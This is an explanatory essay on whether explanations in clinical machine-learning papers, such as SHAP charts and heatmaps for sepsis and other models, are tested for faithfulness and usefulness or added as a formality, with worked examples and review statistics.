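# Explainability as a checkbox in clinical machine learning research

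## What it means to explain a clinical model, and what the criticism says

A clinical prediction model estimates a patient's chance of having or developing a condition from data such as laboratory results, vital signs or images. Researchers now build many such models with machine learning, in which a program works out a rule from thousands of past cases. The rule is often far too large for a person to read, so papers tend to include an explanation, usually a chart or heatmap of what influenced the model's output. Critics say that many of these explanations are a formality, included because reviewers and readers expect them, and that authors seldom check whether they are correct or help anyone.

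### A 30% risk and a bar chart

In a hypothetical but ordinary case, a 68-year-old woman is in an emergency department with a fever and signs of infection. The hospital's model estimates a 30% risk that within four hours she will develop sepsis, a runaway response to infection in which organs begin to fail. A bar chart below the number shows which inputs moved it from 12%, the model's average output for emergency patients. Her raised lactate, a blood marker of tissues under strain, adds 8 percentage points. Her fast breathing adds 5, her low platelet count 4 and her temperature 3, while her normal blood pressure subtracts 2.

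Hospitals already have tools much like this. *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* (Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues, 2024) describes a neural network called COMPOSER, which sends nurses at two San Diego emergency departments an alert with the patient's risk and the model's "top reasons". The Sepsis ImmunoScore, which the US Food and Drug Administration authorized in 2024, calculates the probability of sepsis from up to 22 measurements and displays those that most influenced the result.

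Both are opaque models, or "black boxes", which use ordinary arithmetic but in too many steps for a person to follow. An interpretable model has a decision rule simple enough to read without a separate explanation. With the bedside score qSOFA, for example, a clinician checks alertness, breathing rate and blood pressure, and two or more abnormal findings mark the patient as high-risk. Opaque models appeal to hospitals because they can be more accurate. *The Sepsis ImmunoScore Predicts Sepsis, Mortality, and Deterioration Better than Clinical Scores* (Watson, Updike and colleagues, 2026) compared the ImmunoScore with qSOFA in 6,027 patient encounters at seven US hospitals. Given one patient with sepsis and one without, the ImmunoScore ranked the septic patient higher 82% of the time and qSOFA 67%. Several of the authors work for the company that makes the ImmunoScore, and a comparison with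 a three-item score does not show whether a carefully built interpretable model could do as well.

The woman's bar chart is a post-hoc explanation, meaning that a separate method produced it after the hospital's model had finished training. *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (2025) describes such methods as approximating an opaque model from its record of inputs and outputs. Her chart is also a local explanation, because it concerns one prediction. A global explanation covers the model as a whole, for instance by ranking inputs by their average influence over all patients. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, suggest global explanations for scientific understanding and finding bias, and local ones for justifying a particular decision. Platelet count may rank first across a whole hospital and still matter little to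 one patient's risk. The systematic review *Artificial Intelligence Models for Mortality and Outcome Prediction in Intensive Care Unit Sepsis* found 64 studies with some form of explanation, and most offered a global ranking where a clinician would need an explanation for one patient.

### SHAP, LIME and Grad-CAM

Three methods recur in clinical papers. One is SHAP (Shapley additive explanations), which takes the difference between the model's prediction for one patient and its average prediction, and divides it among the inputs using a rule from game theory for sharing a joint payoff. Each input gets a positive or negative number, as in the woman's bar chart. Averaging the absolute values of these numbers over many patients ranks the inputs by their overall influence on the model's predictions.

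LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) makes many slightly altered copies of one patient's record, runs them through the opaque model and fits a simple model to the results. The simple model's weights are the explanation, and they hold only for patients very similar to this one.

Grad-CAM (gradient-weighted class activation mapping) measures which regions of an image most increased a neural network's score for a given diagnosis. The result appears over the scan as a heatmap, or saliency map, with the most influential regions in the warmest colours.

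SHAP and LIME are feature attribution methods, which give each input a number for its share in a prediction. These numbers do not identify causes. Eight points for lactate means that the woman's lactate raises the model's output, not that lowering her lactate would protect her. *Explainable Retrospective Sepsis Classification Based on Elixhauser Comorbidity Groups* includes this caution with its own SHAP results.

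Explanation methods also differ in what they measure. In *Early Sepsis Detection Using Heterogeneous Structured ICU Data with Explainable Deep Learning*, SHAP tended to rank laboratory values highest, while the network's attention weights, an internal weighting of its inputs, were sometimes higher for vital signs that staff record often. The authors had expected this mismatch because the two techniques address different questions, but a reader who sees only one of the two charts cannot know that they differ. In surgical research, the scoping review *Explainable Machine Learning Predictive Models for Surgical Site Infections* found many studies that reported "feature importance" without specifying which kind.

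### What clinicians asked for

Feature attributions give clinicians something they have asked for. For *What Clinicians Want*, Tonekaboni, Joshi and colleagues (2019) interviewed ten intensive care and emergency clinicians at a children's hospital in Toronto. No such model was in use there yet, so the intensive care staff had to imagine an alarm for imminent cardiac arrest in a patient they had not been worried about, and the emergency staff a high-risk score for a patient who looked well. The clinicians wanted to know which inputs drove the prediction, for the patient in front of them and across patients, so that they could compare the model with their own judgment. They also wanted to know how certain the model was and wanted its inputs to fit current medical evidence. Examples of similar past patients, a type of explanation popular with computer scientists, appealed less to the clinicians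 because they were short of time.

The clinicians saw explanation largely as a way to justify their decisions to patients and colleagues. They said their continued use of a tool would depend on whether it kept proving right about their own patients. The ten volunteers were a small and friendly sample, already familiar with machine learning. In the interviews, they described what they expected to help them, but only a test can establish whether a bar chart does help.

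### Faithful, plausible, useful

An explanation can be judged on its faithfulness, plausibility and usefulness. Faithfulness is how accurately it reflects what the model computes. Plausibility is how reasonable it looks to an expert, whether or not it is faithful. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) found that many researchers in language processing conflated these two qualities, and urged them to keep the two separate. Usefulness is whether people who have the explanation do a stated task better than people who do not.

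The woman's 30% risk score might have risen mainly because a doctor had ordered a lactate test, which doctors tend to do when they already suspect sepsis. If the explanation method assigned the eight points to the lactate result instead, any physician would find the chart plausible, but it would be unfaithful. The hospital would not learn what it would most want to know, that the model's output partly reflects the doctor's own suspicion. A better method would put the test order at the top of the chart. The nurse might find that odd, but the chart would be faithful, and its oddness would expose the flaw. Even a chart that is both faithful and plausible can change nothing, if the nurse has already seen the lactate, the breathing rate and the platelets on her screen and was about to call the doctor anyway.

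Jacovi and Goldberg use a thought experiment to show that an explanation can be useful without being faithful. A system explains a model's output by highlighting random content words in the text when the output is correct and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users find the highlighted words more convincing, so they accept correct outputs more often and perform better, although the highlighting has nothing to do with how the model reached its answer. For a sepsis model, the equivalent would be a bar chart that shows textbook signs of infection when the predicted risk is right and the patient's postcode when it is wrong. Nurses in a trial could do very well with that chart even if none of its bars reflected how the model calculated the risk.

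Plausibility is the easiest of these properties to check, and authors often use it as a substitute for the others. *BOBM*, a paper on a sepsis model, reports that platelet count and creatinine (a marker of kidney function) led the SHAP ranking, and takes this as an indication that the model had learned to prioritize the right variables. *Machine Learning-Augmented Triage for Sepsis* likewise treats the match between its top SHAP inputs and established sepsis markers as support for its model's clinical validity. The comparison has some value because explanations let clinicians catch implausible model behaviour, as the cardiac surgery review *Better Discrimination, Unchanged Practice* points out. A ranking with postcode at the top, for example, would be a clear warning. But although a faithful explanation of a sound model would match the textbook, an unfaithful explanation of a flawed model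 can match it too.

Jacovi and Goldberg go further and argue that human judgment has no place in a test of faithfulness, since a person who already knew what the model computes would not need the explanation. One alternative is to change the model's inputs. If lactate accounts for much of the woman's predicted risk, replacing her value with an ordinary one should lower the 30% noticeably, and changing an input with a negligible bar should not. Jacovi and Goldberg do not expect any method to pass such tests everywhere, because every explanation simplifies and so loses something. They want faithfulness to be measured in degrees, and a judgment of how much is enough for a given use. A single counterexample therefore does not make a post-hoc method worthless.

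### Three levels of evaluation

Doshi-Velez and Kim sort the possible tests by who takes part and how close the task is to real work. In application-grounded evaluation, experts do the real task or a shortened version of it. For the sepsis model, nurses would decide whether to call a doctor, some with the bar chart and some without, and researchers would compare their decisions. In human-grounded evaluation, lay people do a simpler task that keeps the essence of the real one. Volunteers might use the inputs and the explanation to predict the model's output, or work out what would have to change to alter it. Functionally-grounded evaluation involves no people and uses a formal measure, such as the number of inputs in the explanation, as a proxy for quality. Doshi-Velez and Kim consider this most appropriate once human studies have validated the kind of model in question.

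Doshi-Velez and Kim do not expect every paper to include an evaluation with experts, whose time is expensive. They argue that "the claim of the research should match the type of the evaluation". If a researcher claims that a chart will help doctors make decisions, the evaluation should test it with doctors making decisions.

In *Interpretability of an FDA-authorized AI/ML sepsis diagnostic tool improved by SHAP values*, Watson, Staples and colleagues (2026) showed 30 clinicians the ImmunoScore's display for real patient cases, with and without SHAP values. The clinicians read the values correctly in 235 of 240 assessments and reported in all 240 that the values improved their understanding of how the algorithm produced its result. All 30 preferred the display with SHAP values. This is good evidence that clinicians can read SHAP values and like having them. But the primary outcomes were correct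 reading and self-reported understanding, which don't show whether the values were faithful to the algorithm or led to better decisions.

Boussina and colleagues studied COMPOSER in clinical use. After it went live, 9.5% of patients with sepsis died in hospital, compared with the 11.4% that their statistical model projected without it. But the alert always included the "top reasons", so no group of nurses received the risk alone. Even if the alert caused the whole fall in deaths, the study doesn't show how much the explanation contributed, if anything.

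### The criticism, in three claims

The warning about checkboxes comes from within the field. In *Explainable AI in Cancer Imaging*, Fotopoulos, Ladakis and colleagues (2026) reviewed 371 studies, few of which had tested their explanations with quantitative measures. They caution that without systematic validation, explainability risks becoming a "checkbox" feature, and they question whether explanations support clinical decisions or merely justify the model's output afterwards. Checkbox use, in this sense, means including an explanation because others expect one, without stating its purpose or running a test it could fail.

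The complaint combines three claims, about timing, testing and rewards. Any one of them could be true while the others are false.

Critics say that researchers add explanations late. The guide *Ten key considerations for developing interpretable risk prediction models* places SHAP and LIME after the choice of the best model. This order is not itself a fault, since post-hoc methods come after training by definition. It becomes a problem if researchers also wait until then to choose the explanation's purpose, when the explanation can no longer change the model or the conclusions. In *Beyond Technocratic XAI*, Dhar, Brandl and colleagues (2025) recommend deciding beforehand who needs the explanation, what they need explained and how to deliver it. For example, a doctor and a patient would need different things from the same disease-detection system. Evidence against the criticism would include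 protocols that settled these points before the results came in, and papers in which an explanation led researchers to drop an input, correct an error in the data or abandon a model.

Critics claim that authors publish explanations without testing them. *Machine Learning Prediction of ICU Mortality and Length of Stay in Atrial Fibrillation*, for example, states that it did not evaluate how clinicians understand or use its SHAP output. A representative sample of clinical papers would refute the claim if most had run a test of faithfulness or usefulness that the explanation could have failed. Outside medicine, the evidence is mixed. In *Position: Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods*, Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) used a language model to classify 617 explainability papers from three leading machine-learning conferences. They found that 56% claimed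 to evaluate faithfulness, but only 11% included a user study. Most of those papers are by people who invent explanation methods, whereas clinical authors usually borrow them. A defender could compare a borrowed method to a standard blood test, which nobody revalidates in every paper that uses it. The comparison would hold if a method that proved faithful on one model and dataset could be relied on to be faithful on the next. Fotopoulos and colleagues cite comparative work in medical imaging that suggests otherwise, with accuracy and stability varying substantially between applications.

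The claim about rewards is meant to explain the other two. It says that researchers behave this way because a chart helps a paper get through review and a test of the chart does not. This claim is the hardest to establish because it concerns motives and institutions. It would be weaker if papers with untested explanations fared no better with journals than papers without any, if reviewers regularly asked for tests, or if researchers added explanations because they found them useful. Moshkovitz and colleagues surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners who had used explanation methods, in medicine and elsewhere, and found some support for each side. Sixteen had chosen their method partly for its popularity and only ten partly for its research backing, which supports the critics. But only three named regulatory compliance as a goal, eighteen wanted to debug their models, and 26 said the explanations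 had helped them moderately or significantly.

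## How an explanation is added to a finished study

The critics' claim about timing is easiest to judge by following one paper from its data to its discussion. In *An interpretable machine learning model for early prediction of Escherichia coli infection* (2025), Yang, Zou and colleagues built a model to identify intensive care patients with *E. coli*, a gut bacterium that often infects the urinary tract and the blood. Their study is a fair one to examine because the guide *Ten key considerations for developing interpretable risk prediction models* uses it as its worked example.

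### From a public dataset to a winning model

Yang and colleagues took their data from MIMIC-IV, a public database of intensive care records from one Boston hospital. Their dataset covered 52,554 patients, 4,157 of whom had an *E. coli* infection. They started with about a hundred candidate inputs and removed those that had many missing values or largely duplicated another. They then applied two automatic selection methods, LASSO and Boruta. LASSO is a form of regression that shrinks the weights of uninformative inputs to zero, and Boruta keeps an input only if it predicts better than randomly shuffled data. Twenty-eight inputs passed both.

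The researchers trained eight algorithms on these inputs and compared them on patients held back from training. Their main score was the AUC (area under the curve), the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen infected patient above an uninfected one. They kept the support vector machine, which had the highest AUC at 0.745. Random forest and XGBoost, which both combine many decision trees, scored 0.742 and 0.739. Logistic regression, a weighted sum that a person can read, scored 0.730.

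Other papers begin similarly. *An interpretable machine learning model for predicting sepsis risk in ICU patients* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) also took its patients from MIMIC-IV, selected inputs with LASSO and trained fourteen models, but it predicted sepsis after bleeding around the brain. *An interpretable machine-learning model for post-admission reassessment of bloodstream infection risk* (Song, Yang and colleagues, 2026) chose inputs with Boruta followed by logistic regression, and added patients from a hospital in Dazhou, China, as an external test. None of this is bad practice, and testing on patients from a second hospital is a strength.

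Up to this point, nobody has had to decide anything about the explanation, although all three titles describe the model as interpretable. *Ten key considerations* recommends the same order and lists SHAP and similar tools seventh.

### The ranking and the patients on display

Yang and colleagues then ran SHAP on the winning model and reported its ranking of the predictors, which began with sex, age, sepsis, sedative use and potassium. They added charts for "a representative patient", an 80-year-old man, without explaining how they chose him. They also put the model online as a calculator that draws a SHAP chart for each new patient. They meant the charts for clinicians but did not specify which decision the charts should improve.

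In *Predicting anti-CCP positivity and early rheumatoid arthritis onset from routine laboratory parameters*, Wang, Chen and Wang (2026) ran SHAP on a different model from the one they recommend, which is less usual. They trained ten models on 500 patients of a rheumatology clinic to predict who would develop rheumatoid arthritis within a year. Logistic regression had the highest AUC, 0.857, and they recommend it for clinical use, but they ran SHAP on a neural network with an AUC of 0.733. They reasoned that a logistic regression's coefficients already explain it, so SHAP adds more for an opaque model. They also checked that the regression's coefficients ranked the same three inputs highest. Even so, most of the paper's explanation describes the network, which they don't recommend using. The network classified 71.4% of patients correctly, less than the 81.4% accuracy of predicting arthritis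 for everyone.

Wang and colleagues show SHAP charts for four patients, all of whom the model had classified correctly, and conclude that its reasoning agrees closely with clinical logic. A chart for one of the many patients the model misclassified would have been more informative, because that chart might have looked just as sensible.

*Machine Learning Prediction of ICU Mortality and Length of Stay*, a study of intensive care patients with an irregular heartbeat, reports its SHAP settings, including the number of patients explained and the reference data, but not how the ranking would change with other settings. The researchers didn't study how clinicians use the SHAP output. They fixed the risk threshold for predicting a death using their development data and applied it unchanged to an older set of patients, but they set no comparable standard for the SHAP ranking. Neither this paper nor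 the others name a result that would have led the researchers to reject their explanation.

### Sixty possible figures

These open choices multiply the number of possible figures. Suppose a team building the emergency department's sepsis model tries five algorithms. It could explain any of them with SHAP, with LIME, or by replacing each input in turn with a typical value and recording how much the prediction changes. All three methods need a reference dataset to supply ordinary values for comparison, and the team could use either all emergency patients or only those with a fever. It could then display patients picked at random or patients whom the model classified correctly and with confidence. The team would therefore choose the one figure it publishes from 5 × 3 × 2 × 2 = 60 possibilities.

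A SHAP chart depends on which patients are in the reference dataset. The 68-year-old woman's chart divided up the 18 percentage points between her 30% risk and the 12% average for all emergency patients. If the reference dataset instead contains only patients with a fever, and their average risk is 24%, SHAP divides up only 6 points. Her temperature, which added 3 points in the first chart, may now add almost nothing, because everyone in the comparison has a fever. Both charts can be correct, but a nurse who sees only one may not realize which group it uses for comparison.

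Many of the 60 figures would look alike, and a team that always keeps the top-scoring algorithm has only 12 to choose from. But the score can be a poor basis for choosing an algorithm. In the *E. coli* study, the 95% confidence intervals for the AUC were 0.726 to 0.764 for the support vector machine and 0.723 to 0.761 for the random forest. A different random split of the patients could easily have put the random forest first, and readers would have seen its ranking instead.

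Data preparation can also change which model performs best. *Classification of knowledge of fertility period among adolescent girls in East Africa* (Birlie, Gashu and colleagues, 2026) used survey answers from 40,664 girls to predict who knew when in the menstrual cycle pregnancy is most likely. Logistic regression did best on the original training data. After the researchers balanced the two groups, partly by adding artificial cases, a random forest did best, and they explained that model with SHAP.

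How much such choices matter varies from one dataset to another. In *X-Hacking*, Sharma, Mukherjee and colleagues (2024) trained a standard random forest on each of 23 public datasets and noted its top input according to SHAP. They then ran an automated search for other models for an hour per dataset and considered only those more accurate than the first. In about a third of the datasets, the original top input stayed in the top three in all of the better models. In a similar share, it fell out of the top three in almost all of them. On a heart disease dataset, the leading inputs were fairly stable, but greater height appeared to lower the risk in some of the better models and to raise it or make no difference in others.

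Sharma and colleagues use "X-hacking" to mean deliberately searching for a model with a convenient explanation. They also note that choices made after seeing the data can distort a result even if no one means to mislead. Nothing in the clinical papers suggests a deliberate search, but readers cannot tell whether nearly every good model would have produced the same ranking or whether it depended on how the data happened to be split.

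*Equally Good, Yet Different* (2026) proposes a measure of this freedom. It takes all the models that perform almost as well as the best one and records which inputs rank near the top for each. The score is 0 if the models all share at least one top input, and 1 if no input appears there consistently. Even at a score of 0, the rest of the ranking can differ between models, because they need to share only one top input.

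### Why the discussion section cannot refute the explanation

In the discussion section, researchers compare the ranking with medical knowledge. Yang and colleagues found that older age and female sex raised the predicted risk of *E. coli* infection, as in an earlier study. They gave biological reasons for both, such as weaker immunity in old age and the shorter female urethra.

The result for sedatives was harder to explain. Earlier research had linked sedation to more infections, but in this model it lowered the predicted risk. The researchers called this paradoxical and offered several possible reasons. Sedated patients may get closer nursing, staff may remove their catheters promptly, and the sedative midazolam acts against *E. coli* in the laboratory. They also acknowledged that the model might have learned local habits of care. In the next paragraph, they recommended cautious use of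 sedatives, although the opposite finding would have supported that advice.

Birlie and colleagues treat expected and unexpected results similarly. Girls who had heard of family planning were more likely to know their fertile days, and the researchers cite earlier studies that agree. Girls who had heard of sexually transmitted infections were also more likely to know them. The researchers found no earlier study that supported this second result, and suggested that lessons about infections often cover the menstrual cycle too. The suggestion is reasonable, but the survey analysis did not test it.

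In the arthritis study, two blood markers of inflammation, ESR and CRP, ranked highest, which Wang and colleagues considered biologically well founded. Anti-CCP, an antibody highly specific to rheumatoid arthritis, ranked only eleventh. They called this "an important methodological finding" about how much information routine blood tests hold in combination. One of their four patients had a raised level of the antibody, yet according to SHAP it lowered the patient's predicted risk of arthritis. The researchers took this to show the advantage of combining many inputs over relying on a single marker. But the network may have learned something wrong about the antibody, or the SHAP estimate may have been inaccurate.

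Any of these interpretations could be right. But if researchers read agreement with medical knowledge as confirmation and disagreement as discovery, they will discuss the chart favourably whatever ranking it shows. A favourable discussion is then no evidence that the chart is faithful, because an unfaithful chart would have received one too.

Published papers may understate how often researchers change a model because its feature ranking looks wrong. A team that found postcode ranked first and removed it might report only the revised model.

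*Ten key considerations* does include tests that an explanation can fail. It advises researchers to repeat SHAP on, for example, 1,000 resampled versions of the data, and to fail a model if its leading inputs change rank substantially or switch direction. This can expose an unstable explanation, but not a method that is consistently wrong. The guide's check for clinical plausibility is weaker, because researchers need to reconsider a model dominated by implausible inputs only if they have no justification for them. Yang and colleagues had several justifications for the unexpected direction of their sedative result. The guide lists sedative use among their study's key predictors without mentioning that direction. It suggests improvements to the study, including external validation and an analysis of subgroups, but not the stability test.

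In *From Explainable to Explained AI*, Schirris, Marcus and colleagues (2025) treat a heatmap as a measurement. They define an explanation as a statement of what a model does that predicts its output in new cases, so that someone can check it and find it wrong. They tried this with an existing model that estimates the risk from colorectal cancer using images of tissue. Earlier analyses suggested that the model gave higher scores to aggressive tumours and tumours growing into fat, and lower scores to well-formed tissue with immune cells.

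The researchers then moved a small window across the images to view one feature at a time, and recorded how the score changed. Fat among tumour cells raised it, as the explanation predicted. But healthy glands often raised it too, when they should have lowered it. Immune cells raised it in one example and lowered it in others. The researchers picked the examples by hand and studied only one model, but the counterexamples still showed that a medically sensible explanation was incomplete.

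They also gave a language model, GPT-4o, a description of each image and a written explanation of the cancer model, and asked it to predict whether the cancer model's score would be high or low. Across 132 images, its predictions had an AUC of 0.62 both with the detailed explanation and with a one-line explanation that tumour cells raise the score and immune cells lower it. The test was coarse, but it provided no evidence that the extra detail helped to predict the score.

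### Decisions that an earlier explanation could have changed

An explanation made while a study can still be changed can help improve it, for example by revealing a problem with how the outcome is defined. In *Supervised Machine Learning Models for Predicting Sepsis-Associated Liver Injury*, Lei, Zhai and colleagues (2025) counted a patient as having liver injury if two blood results, bilirubin and the INR, both rose above set limits between one day and one week after admission to intensive care. SHAP then ranked bilirubin and prothrombin time among the most important inputs. Laboratories calculate the INR from prothrombin time, a clotting test, so the model was partly predicting later results of two tests from earlier results of the same tests.

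Lei and colleagues instead explained the ranking through physiology. They noted that prothrombin time mattered much more than another clotting test, and suggested this was because it reflects the liver's ability to make proteins. The definition of the outcome is a simpler explanation. Some laboratory inputs may also have been measured after the injury began, since they came from the first 72 hours and the injury could begin after 24. If the researchers had seen the ranking early, they could have changed the definition, restricted the inputs to the first day, or tested whether their model did better than bilirubin and the INR alone. The arthritis study has a similar overlap, because the criteria that define the disease include ESR and CRP.

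The choice of inputs could change too. In the *E. coli* study, sepsis ranked third, and the researchers discuss how it makes patients more vulnerable to a new infection. But their selection criteria did not exclude patients who already had *E. coli* on admission, and in those patients the bacterium may have caused the sepsis. Seeing the ranking early could have led the researchers to separate these patients from those infected after admission. They could also have removed sedative use from the inputs and measured how much the model's accuracy fell.

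An early look can also show what data are missing. A hospital still collecting data could start to record why and when each patient received a sedative. Researchers who use a public database can't collect new data, but they may be able to extract the times of treatments and test results. In the study of patients with an irregular heartbeat, the model for length of stay accounted for only 3.8% of the variation among the older set of patients. The researchers attribute this partly to bed availability and discharge planning, which their inputs did not cover. The low score was a clearer warning of this gap than the SHAP chart, which ranked body temperature first and did not show what was missing.

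The fourth decision is the type of model. In the *E. coli* study, logistic regression scored only 0.015 below the best model. If Yang and colleagues had first decided that clinicians needed to see how the inputs produce the risk, they might have accepted the lower score and chosen a model that people can read directly.

Researchers who revise a study in response to an explanation risk adjusting the model to suit the patients they will test it on. To avoid this, they would need to make the early charts from the training data and leave the test patients' data untouched until the end.

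### Exploratory and confirmatory explanation

A fair defense of current practice is that researchers often run SHAP to look for ideas. This is exploratory analysis, which searches the data for patterns worth pursuing. Confirmatory analysis tests a stated idea on data that wasn't used to form it. In exploratory work, it does no harm to produce the chart last or to start without expectations. Yang and colleagues' result for sedatives is a reasonable starting point for further work, and they call for large prospective studies of the question.

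Problems arise when a paper draws confirmatory conclusions from an exploratory chart. *Machine Learning Prediction of ICU Mortality and Length of Stay* rightly labels its findings on length of stay exploratory, but it also describes the SHAP results for that model as "coherent and clinically intuitive". They may well be, but the model explains so little of the variation in length of stay that it is poor evidence about what keeps patients in intensive care, even if the chart represents the model accurately. Lei and colleagues go further, suggesting that clinicians should consider liver damage caused by mechanical ventilation, partly because ventilation had a high SHAP value. Ventilated patients are usually sicker, which could produce the same value even if ventilation did the liver no harm.

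To confirm an explanation, researchers first have to decide whether their claim is about the model or about patients. They can test whether sedation lowers the model's predicted risk by changing the sedation entry in new patients' records. Testing whether sedation protects patients from *E. coli* requires a study designed to establish cause and effect.

Lei and colleagues had a good opportunity for a confirmatory test, because they had a second database of 4,236 patients from many US hospitals. They could have written down the leading inputs and their directions from the first database, then checked whether the same pattern appeared in the second. They report the model's accuracy in both databases, but no comparison of the rankings. They cite the agreement of several models on the important inputs as evidence of robustness, but some of that agreement was to be expected because their final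 model combined three of the others.

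## How often explanations are tested

Several teams have tried to measure what share of papers test their explanations. Their estimates range from below 1% to above 50%, mostly because the teams included different papers and counted different things as a test.

### Cancer imaging

Fotopoulos and colleagues provide the most direct count in medicine. They searched PubMed and Scopus for studies from 2017 to 2024 that applied machine learning to cancer scans such as CT, MRI, ultrasound and mammograms. They kept only studies that focused on explainability, excluding those that mentioned it superficially. Of the 371 remaining studies, 305 used post-hoc explanations, 21 used interpretable models and 45 combined the two.

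The reviewers found no validation of the explanation in 178 studies (48%). Some of these studies may not have needed any, because an interpretable model has no separate explanation that could misrepresent it. Even if all 21 studies with only interpretable models were among the 178, 157 of the other 350 (45%) would still have an untested post-hoc explanation.

The reviewers also sorted the 193 studies that reported some validation. Of these, 104 relied on experts or other users, 74 combined methods, 10 used quantitative metrics and 8 compared the explanation with clinical knowledge. These numbers add up to 196, which the reviewers attributed to overlap between the categories. That is a little odd, since studies that combined methods had their own category, but a difference of three has no real effect on the result.

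Most metrics in the quantitative category, such as the AUC, measure the quality of the model's predictions, not its explanations. A model can detect tumours with an AUC of 0.95 while its heatmap highlights a region that had no influence on the result. Among the studies that drew on clinical knowledge, the reviewers mention a more relevant check, which tested whether explanations were stable by seeing if the same features stood out in every subset of the data.

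About three-quarters of the ultrasound and mammography studies reported validating their explanations, compared with fewer than half of the CT and MRI studies. Expert review accounts for most of the gap. Around 61% of the ultrasound and mammography studies used it, compared with 32% of the CT studies and 26% of the MRI studies. Clinicians' time is scarce whatever the type of scan, so these differences suggest that many more researchers could at least have shown their explanations to an expert.

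### What an expert's approval is worth

According to Fotopoulos and colleagues, researchers typically asked radiologists or other clinicians whether an explanation looked reasonable or matched their own thinking. Such a review tests plausibility, but it tests faithfulness only if experts tend to reject unfaithful explanations, which they may have no way to recognize.

A radiologist's approval of a heatmap is weak evidence that it is faithful if she would also approve most unfaithful ones. In a hypothetical example, half of all heatmaps are faithful, and she approves 90% of those. She also approves 80% of the unfaithful ones, because most of them happen to cover the tumour too. Out of 100 heatmaps, she approves 45 faithful and 40 unfaithful ones, so her approval raises the chance that a heatmap is faithful from 50% to only 53%. If she approved just 20% of the unfaithful ones, the chance would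 rise to 82%.

Researchers can test whether a radiologist's approval of heatmaps is evidence of their faithfulness by including some that they know to be wrong. For instance, they could train a second model on randomly shuffled diagnoses and mix its heatmaps with the real ones, without telling the radiologist which are which. If she approves both sets equally often, her approval is not evidence of faithfulness.

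Expert review is still useful. A radiologist may notice that a heatmap highlights a label in the corner of the scan, or that it is unlikely to help clinicians because nobody could make sense of it during a busy shift.

Far fewer cancer imaging studies count as having validated their explanations if expert and user feedback is excluded. At most 92 of the 371 studies (25%) used any other form of validation, and that includes studies whose metrics only measured predictions.

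### Kidney disease and brain tumours

Fotopoulos and colleagues looked for papers about explainability, so their review can't show how many clinical papers include an explanation. Two other reviews can show this for their own specialties.

Suleiman, Garba and colleagues (2026), in *From chronic kidney disease classification to genuine early prediction*, searched Scopus for studies that used AI to detect or predict chronic kidney disease. Their search covered 2021 to August 2026 and had no term for explainability. Of the 169 studies they included, 16 (9.5%) reported an explicit explanation method. Seven of the 16 used SHAP, two of them together with LIME. Some of the other 153 may have used interpretable models, since logistic regression appears in 34 of the 169 studies and decision trees in 24, though often alongside other algorithms.

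None of the 16 studies had what the reviewers call comprehensive clinician-centred validation. The standard is demanding, because Suleiman and colleagues wanted evidence that clinicians consistently found the explanations accurate, understandable, useful and beneficial for decisions. A study in which two kidney specialists approved a SHAP chart would probably fall short, but could count as validated in the cancer imaging review. The sample is also small. Even if 15% of all such studies met the standard, a sample of 16 would include none of them about 7% of the time.

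Brak, Kaymakcioglu and colleagues (2026), in *A systematic review of machine learning approaches for MRI-based brain tumor analysis*, searched four databases for studies published between January 2018 and March 2026. They found an explanation method in 40 of 213 studies (18.8%) and none in 130. They could not tell in the other 43, which did not address the subject. They counted whether an explanation was present but not whether anyone had tested it. For 8 of the 15 studies whose methods they list, they could not specify the kind of explanation.

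A low figure is sometimes acceptable. In 75 of the brain tumour studies, the model only outlined the tumour, and a radiologist can check an outline directly against the scan. An explanation matters more when the model outputs a diagnosis or a risk that the scan does not plainly show.

Both reviews suggest that most papers in these specialties contain no explanation. Untested explanations may be common among papers that present their models as explainable, but many clinical machine-learning papers have none.

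### Studies that did involve users

For *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare*, Donoso-Guzmán, Sirka Kacafírková and colleagues (2025) started with 13,860 records from five databases. They narrowed these to 274 healthcare papers and kept 82 that had evaluated an explanation with suitable users.

The 274 papers were much more likely than usual to contain a user evaluation, because the reviewers had searched for words such as "user" and "experiment" and removed papers whose titles and abstracts gave no sign of one. The 30% figure (82 of 274) is therefore not the share of all healthcare papers that test their explanations with people. Even in this selected group, 84 papers had no user study, another 39 did not evaluate the explanation, and 18 recruited people without the relevant knowledge, for example by giving a breast cancer task to participants with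 no medical background.

The 82 studies that passed did better in this respect, since 75 of them included people with medical training. They had 34.5 participants on average, but many were small. Twenty-one of the purely quantitative studies, about half, had 16 participants or fewer, and only six of those 21 acknowledged the sample size as a limitation.

A study with so few people can easily miss a real benefit or report one that doesn't exist. Suppose eight nurses see the sepsis model's risk estimate with its bar chart, eight others see the estimate alone, and each nurse makes a decision about one patient. Six nurses with the chart decide correctly (75%), compared with four without it (50%). If the chart made no difference, chance alone would still produce a gap at least this big, in either direction, about 60% of the time. Asking every nurse about many patients would make the result more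 precise, but the eight nurses in each group may still not be typical of other nurses.

### The wider field

Researchers outside medicine have complained about missing tests for years. Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) summarize several earlier counts in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*. Miller and colleagues examined 23 papers from a 2017 workshop on explainable AI, none of which included empirical testing. Nauta and colleagues (2023) surveyed about 300 papers from leading AI conferences in *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods*. One in five evaluated explanations with users, and one in three offered only anecdotal evidence, meaning a few examples that looked convincing. The four correctly classified patients in the arthritis study would be evidence of this kind.

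With a librarian's help, Suh and colleagues searched Scopus for papers and preprints from the whole field of explainable AI and found 18,254. They narrowed these to papers whose title or abstract had a word like "human" or "user" just before a word like "test", "evaluation" or "interview", and read the 253 that remained. Sixteen were off topic, and 109 had not tested the explanation with people, although their abstracts had suggested some human involvement. The other 128, or 0.7% of the 18,254, had tested it with people.

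Nobody read the other 18,001 papers, which weakens this figure. The search would have missed an abstract that mentioned only a "user study", because "study" was not a search term. It would also have missed one reporting that twelve radiologists had rated the heatmaps. Suh and colleagues accept that their search was imprecise but point out that even ten times as many tests would raise the share to only 7%.

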